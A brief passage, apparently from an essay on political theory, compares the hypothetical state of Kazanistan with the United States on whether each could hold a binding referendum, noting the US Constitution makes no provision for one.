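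Kazanistan might even find the test easier to pass, because its rulers could promise to obey a referendum without changing the rest of the constitution. The United States has never held a national referendum, and its Constitution does not provide for one. Congress could organise an advisory vote, but a binding one would probably require a constitutional amendment, which three-quarters of the states would have to ratify.
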